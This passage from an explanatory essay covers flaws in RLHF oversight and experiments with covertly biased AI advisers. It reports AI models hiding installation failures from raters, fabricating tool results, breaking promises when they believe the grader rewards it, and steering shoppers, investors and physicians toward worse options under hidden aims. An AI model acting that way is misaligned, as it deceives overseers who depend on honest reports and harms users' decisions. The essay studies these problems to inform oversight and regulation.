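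J_obs would predict this lean towards good news, but it could also arise without training on approval, because an agent may not notice that something went wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on their instructions. Almost all of these fabrications occurred when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure. Agents told about the failure reported it honestly, whereas an agent trained to hide bad news should have hidden it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a test that separates the two explanations by giving every model the same known failure and checking only what it reports.

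*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to showing an effect of training. The researchers took early and late snapshots of a model during reinforcement learning and gave each snapshot one of two beliefs: that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, or the reverse. The early snapshot broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late snapshot broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the gap between its two rates was much larger than the early snapshot's. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log. Later in training, then, the model's honesty depended more on what it thought would score well, which is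 reassuring only if graders can recognise honesty.

### Working back from what she believed

If developers knew what the human believed when she gave a rating, they could apply the rating to what she thought had happened. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. A developer who knew this could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward that instead of placing the hand in front of the ball.

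Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a second installation example. Suppose installing Python is worth 1, adding the package NumPy is worth another 5, and a failed attempt at NumPy subtracts 1. The log doesn't mention NumPy when it installs successfully, so the human evaluator can't tell a success from an assistant that stopped after Python. If she is 90 percent sure that no mention means success, she rates such a log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Ordinary RLHF then produces an assistant that stops after Python and receives that rating for work worth 1.

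A developer who knows about the 90 percent can recover her values. Her other ratings show that a failed attempt is 1 point worse than doing nothing, and that Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0, so Python alone is worth 1. If x is the value of a silent success, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5, so x = 6. With these values, the assistant installs NumPy.

The method fails in the CUDA example, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes. She rates the silent log at −2 and thinks both explanations equally likely. Her rating fits the true values, 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, but it fits −5 for stopping and 1 for a hidden failure just as well. Her other ratings don't help, because a completely empty log could mean either that the assistant did nothing or that it tried CUDA without the drivers and hid the failure. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for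 the differences that no rating could reveal, and more data of the same kind can't reduce it.

Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method on four cases, two from each example. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method chose the right one in three, although they attributed one of these to luck because the ratings had not determined the answer. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors.

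When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the errors in the assumed beliefs must be depends on the case. For example, suppose she is 10 percent sure that a silent log means NumPy is installed, and she rates it at 1.5. A developer who assumes she is 5 percent sure will conclude that a silent success is worth 11 instead of 6.

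### Beliefs about features

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that she thinks in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let wᵢ be how much she values feature i, and eᵢ(o) how strongly she believes it is present after seeing o. Her rating is then

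rating of o = Σᵢ eᵢ(o) wᵢ

The true value of the work applies the same weights to the features that are actually present. This also covers work she can see in full but can't judge, such as a long mathematical proof. The proof may lack the feature "correct" even though she believes it is present.

Suppose she cares about a firm grasp and a smooth movement, and in every video she believes either both are present or neither is. If she rates the good videos at 4, her weights on grasp and movement could be 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, and the robot might learn to move smoothly without holding anything. Her rating of one video in which she believes the grasp was firm but the movement jerky would reveal both weights. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. This holds if her beliefs across all the observations are varied enough to cover, in combination, every mixture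 of features that can really occur.

Developers don't have a list of her features either. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a different belief model if it can represent all the values and ratings that are possible under the true one. If this substitute is also complete, it leads to the right values. They suggest building one from a large language model's internal features, hoping that human concepts are simple combinations of these, but they haven't tested this.

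A belief model would also have to include what she expects of the assistant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who prefers a risky route because she assumes the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent is clumsy, her preference can lead to disaster. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's preferences by priming them with different ideas of what the agent could do.

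A simpler approach is to let evaluators see everything in some cases. In the CUDA example with even odds, they could inspect the machine itself in a random share of cases and rate the other logs as before. A hidden failure gets −5 when they inspect and −2 when they don't, while a reported failure always gets −4. Reporting a failure then scores better on average only if they inspect more than two thirds of the cases. If they can inspect only one in ten, they have to take off more than 17 extra points for each hidden failure they find. Neither more inspections nor larger penalties will work for a proof that none of the evaluators can follow.

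## Experiments with AI advisers that have hidden aims

Training can leave an assistant with aims that its users don't share. A company can also give it such aims by writing a sales target into its hidden instructions. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the human knows which rule the assistant follows, but most real users don't. Several research teams have therefore given AI advisers a secret aim and measured how far people follow their advice.

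### A hidden target worth 100 points

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral adviser was told to do what was best for the user. The "target" adviser was told to steer her towards a specific bad option. It would score 100 points if she came to prefer that option, 50 if she preferred another bad one and nothing if she preferred the best one. The "tactics" adviser had the same target and scoring, plus a list of influence techniques from psychology, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The journal PNAS published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

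Each participant worked through three situations, which gave 699 observations. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a website for clothes. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. Every situation had four options, three of them bad. For the purchases, the bad options were a product that didn't exist, one that went over budget and one that looked cheap but required a subscription. For the personal problems, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

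| | Neutral | Target | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Personal problems: switched to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Personal problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

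These figures come from the results section of the 2025 version. Its abstract gives 35.8 percent instead of 28.3 for the neutral adviser on purchases, and 62.3 instead of 61.4 for the target adviser. For the PNAS version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points towards the inferior option for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The odds of preferring that option rose five- to eightfold.

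The list of tactics made no reliable difference, but the target adviser already had the user's answers to a personality questionnaire and instructions to consider her vulnerabilities. The comparison therefore shows only that a list of techniques added little to what GPT-4o could already do. The list may also have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to notice. On purchases, 28.9 percent of the people who talked to the tactics adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent for the target adviser and none for the neutral one.

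The researchers decided in advance which option was best. Participants played a user with a ready-made request and budget, so they all worked from the same assigned values rather than their own. Deciding the best option in advance is reasonable for a fitness tracker, since a product that doesn't exist can't meet anyone's needs. It is more doubtful for the quarrel with a friend, where a participant who would rather vent than work out a plan counted as making a harmful choice. People might defend their own values more firmly than assigned ones, but they might also do worse, because they wouldn't have a written list of requirements to check the advice against.

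### Two funds that track the same index

The choices in that experiment were hypothetical. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid people according to what they chose, and one option was better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Participants set up a savings plan and picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. If someone pays in x each period, her final savings are

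(x − β)(1 − α) × growth of the index

where β is a commission on each payment and α is the share the provider takes at the end. Growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. One provider took 9 percent at the end, and the other took 3 percent but charged three times the commission. Suppose the commissions are 1 and 3 dollars. For someone who pays in 20 dollars, the first fund is better, because 19 × 0.91 = 17.29 and 17 × 0.97 = 16.49. For someone who pays in 100, the second is better, at 94.09 against 90.09. The ranking changes at about 33 dollars.

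Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 64 percent of participants without advice chose the better fund. Others could consult a chatbot that secretly promoted one of the funds, chosen by coin toss. Among them, 87 percent chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34 percent did when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund in 99 percent of 1,000 neutral test runs, so it could have advised them well. Most participants with access to the chatbot sent it only one message.

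Greubel and colleagues estimate that a chatbot promoting the better fund raises the share of investors who choose correctly by 23.6 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowers it by 29.3. Consulting the chatbot therefore improves an investor's chance of choosing correctly only if she is more than 55 percent sure that it is promoting the better fund. Human advisers who earned a commission were less effective. When they promoted the worse fund, 49 percent of investors still chose correctly. Advisers who worked in finance were more effective than other human advisers, but less effective than the chatbot.

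### Physicians in their own field

Expertise might help, since an expert can compare the advice with what she already knows. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* with 225 physicians who treat critically ill patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician worked on anonymised cases from that field with the same AI model under two sets of instructions. Under one set, the model steered towards the options that a panel of experts considered correct, and under the other, towards options that the panel considered harmful.

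| | Steered towards correct options | Steered towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made a harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The physicians had the final say throughout, but a right to refuse helps only if the person can recognise a bad proposal. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the 2 percent comes from physicians whose AI was steering them towards the right answer. Without any AI, they would probably have made more mistakes.

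### How an advertisement gets into the advice

In all these experiments, somebody told the adviser what to promote, but an assistant can also pick up a bias from material it happens to read. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes placing a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of responses without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it. In four cases the share rose from zero to 100 percent.

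The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations among medically acceptable treatments and didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. A physician who checked such an answer would find nothing wrong with it, but the patient's values should matter most when several treatments are acceptable. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9 percent of a subset of written answers.

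The experiment didn't test whether patients or physicians then followed the advice. It shows how a bias can enter an assistant, and the fund and physician experiments show how people respond to a biased one, but no study has yet traced an advertisement's effect through an assistant to a prescription.

### Why political opinions move less

Research on political persuasion seems to give conflicting results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss policies by text message with either an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement with the position they argued for by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another of their experiments, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Conversations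 with professional fundraisers raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 7 pence, and conversations with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

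The covert political chatbot likely had a weak effect because it had to wait for its subject to come up. Secrecy alone can't explain the result, because the fund chatbot also hid its aim and still moved choices by nearly 30 points. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is less reassuring for shopping or medicine, where users raise the decision themselves and want a recommendation.

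People also usually have an opinion about economic policy before the conversation starts and keep hearing about it from other sources, whereas few have a settled view on two nearly identical index funds. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A purchase is complete long before the effect fades, but an opinion has to last until election day to change a vote. This may partly explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such strong persuasion outside experiments. These explanations are still guesses, because the experiments on products and on politics used different models, measures and conversation lengths.

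Talking to an AI doesn't always change people's decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot, another person or nobody about a donation. Participants found the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, but all three groups gave the same amount. Those chatbots acted as advisers, whereas the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had instructions to raise money.

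### Steering without lying

The advisers with hidden aims were often free to lie, so we can't infer from their success what an honest but one-sided adviser could do. A clean test would give two advisers the same hidden target and forbid only one of them from saying anything false. None of these experiments did this, but some came close.

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the tactics adviser used fabricated information in 3.9 percent of its replies about purchases and 1.9 percent of those about personal problems. It tried to make users feel good or diverted their attention much more often. Fabrication therefore seems to have played a small part, although one false claim about a product could influence the whole conversation.

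In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists went along with the agent on 86 percent of the choices about the analysis, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

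The way the agent leaned on those four choices was enough on its own to predict 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. When the specialists explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so nobody made a provable mistake. The harm would come if thousands of analysts used an agent with the same lean and all reached the same conclusion only because of that lean.

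In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system talked to people who believed in conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by 11.6 points on average when the AI only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, and by about as much when it had instructions to persuade them. Here the facts led people towards the truth, but an adviser that chose facts to favour a sponsor might be just as convincing.

Users would also struggle to enforce a ban on lying. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people thought it had made things up. The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

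### Warnings, disclosure and second opinions

In theory, a listener who knows what an adviser stands to gain can correct for it. To test this, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as the assistant of the investors' own bank and told them that the bank would profit if they chose the promoted fund. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35 percent of investors chose correctly, almost the same as the 34 percent who did so without the disclosure.

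*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a similar failure in a book-shopping task. One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Only listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Promoted them, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand | 55.5% |
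| Promoted them and concealed that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The label and the warning lowered sales only slightly compared with promotion that carried neither. Sales fell much more when the chatbot had to hide its intent, perhaps because it couldn't recommend the books as strongly. A law that only requires sponsored assistants to disclose their sponsorship could therefore leave most of their influence in place.

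Other warnings have done little better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a chatbot that flattered them, but didn't reliably make them less likely to take its advice. A label that said only that they were talking to an AI changed neither. One possible reason is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, so they rely on it more. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which a writing tool suggested biased endings for the sentences of more than 2,500 people. Their opinions moved towards the views in the suggestions, even when the researchers warned them beforehand or told them afterwards. More hopefully, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching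 about AI gives people some protection against political persuasion by AI.

A second opinion looks more promising in theory. Suppose an investor consults the sponsored chatbot and a neutral one that is right 99 percent of the time. She follows them when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't. If the sponsored chatbot promotes the worse fund, she chooses correctly about half the time instead of 34 percent. If it promotes the better one, she is almost always right. On average she would be right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent without any advice. But Greubel and colleagues didn't test second opinions, and real investors might believe whichever chatbot argued better.

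It may be easier to check the assistant than to prepare the user. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend giving a model the same questions with and without promotional material. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 35 to 47.6 percent, an auditor would need about 240 independent answers under each condition, which a regulator could easily collect but a patient would not. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg likewise argues that transparency about the use of AI isn't enough, and that providers should be required to keep their advice in line with customers' interests, with monitoring and audits.

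### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. It applies to anyone who sells, deploys or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
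- As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, the ban applies even if nobody intended the harm. The preamble also says the ban covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, so a company can't count on a "Sponsored" label as a defence.

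The article doesn't mention withholding true information. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. A list of genuine studies can mislead if the assistant leaves out every unfavourable one, so a selective summary could fall under the ban. The ban is harder to apply to an assistant that merely fails to mention a better product. It would also be hard to apply to Bayesian persuasion of a patient who knows the assistant's rule, because she isn't deceived and on average loses nothing.

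The requirement of significant harm excludes many other cases. A model that steers a physician towards a dangerous treatment would plainly meet it. One that steers an investor towards a slightly more expensive index fund might not, although small fees add up to large sums over 30 years. The models that read drug advertisements would probably be excluded both because nobody told them to favour the drug and because the drugs they chose were mostly suitable.

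For shopping, an older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, addresses omissions more directly. It forbids businesses to leave out material information that an average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to lead her to buy something she wouldn't otherwise buy. The directive doesn't require significant harm, but it covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't help a physician who uses a hospital's assistant or a voter who asks a chatbot about economic policy. Their protection under these two laws depends on whether courts accept that an assistant can deceive someone by leaving something out.
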